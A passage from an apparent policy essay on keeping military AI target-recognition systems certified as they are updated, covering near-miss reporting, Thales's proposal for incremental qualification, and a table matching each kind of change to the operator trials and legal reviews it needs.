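The inspector could then publish a few figures, such as the number of incidents and overdue reports, without revealing where the classifier fails. Reports should also cover near misses. When an operator catches a wrong label and prevents an incident, the Act's reporting rule might never capture the error, and the next operator may miss it. Operators will report fewer near misses if their commanders treat each one as a failure.

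### A new version every week

Software updates make both certificates and reviews outdated. *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, from the French defence company Thales, gives the example of an enemy that covers its tanks with vegetation overnight, so the recogniser misses them the next day. Craters and dust also change how the ground looks. Thales says repeating the whole development process for every update is infeasible because of the time and cost.

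It recommends research into incremental qualification, in which engineers would check each change, assess the risk from the steps they skipped, and report that risk to the military command. It also calls for monitoring the system in use, with automatic fallbacks when something goes wrong. De Cacqueray and colleagues likewise think the civil process may need changes to allow faster updates, and the draft standard doesn't yet cover systems that keep learning in use.

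Thales sells these systems and would benefit from faster approval, but it is right that an old version can also be dangerous. An army that waits six months for a certificate may during that time be using a recogniser that the enemy has already learned to fool. A quick fix is risky too, because a model that has just been trained to find tanks under branches may start to label hay wagons as tanks, and a test that only counts missed tanks wouldn't detect this.

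The amount of retesting could depend on what has changed:

| Change | Test before normal use |
|---|---|
| New training data for the classifier | Replay of old and new recordings, then a short operator trial |
| New wording, colours or alerts on the screen | Full operator trial |
| Shorter countdown or wider limits for Veto mode | Full operator trial and a new legal review |
| Urgent fix during an attack | Replay of recordings; Approve mode only until the operator trial |

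In the earlier example, the short trial with 29 wrong labels took each of the 20 operators about 15 minutes. An army that had the simulator and recordings could repeat such a trial every week, though collecting new recordings would probably take longer than the trial.

Even a clear improvement to the classifier needs an operator trial, because operators learn where a system tends to fail. Those who know that the old version confuses large birds with drones will check carefully for birds. If the new version gets birds right but confuses light aircraft with drones, they may keep checking for birds and approve a shot at an aircraft.
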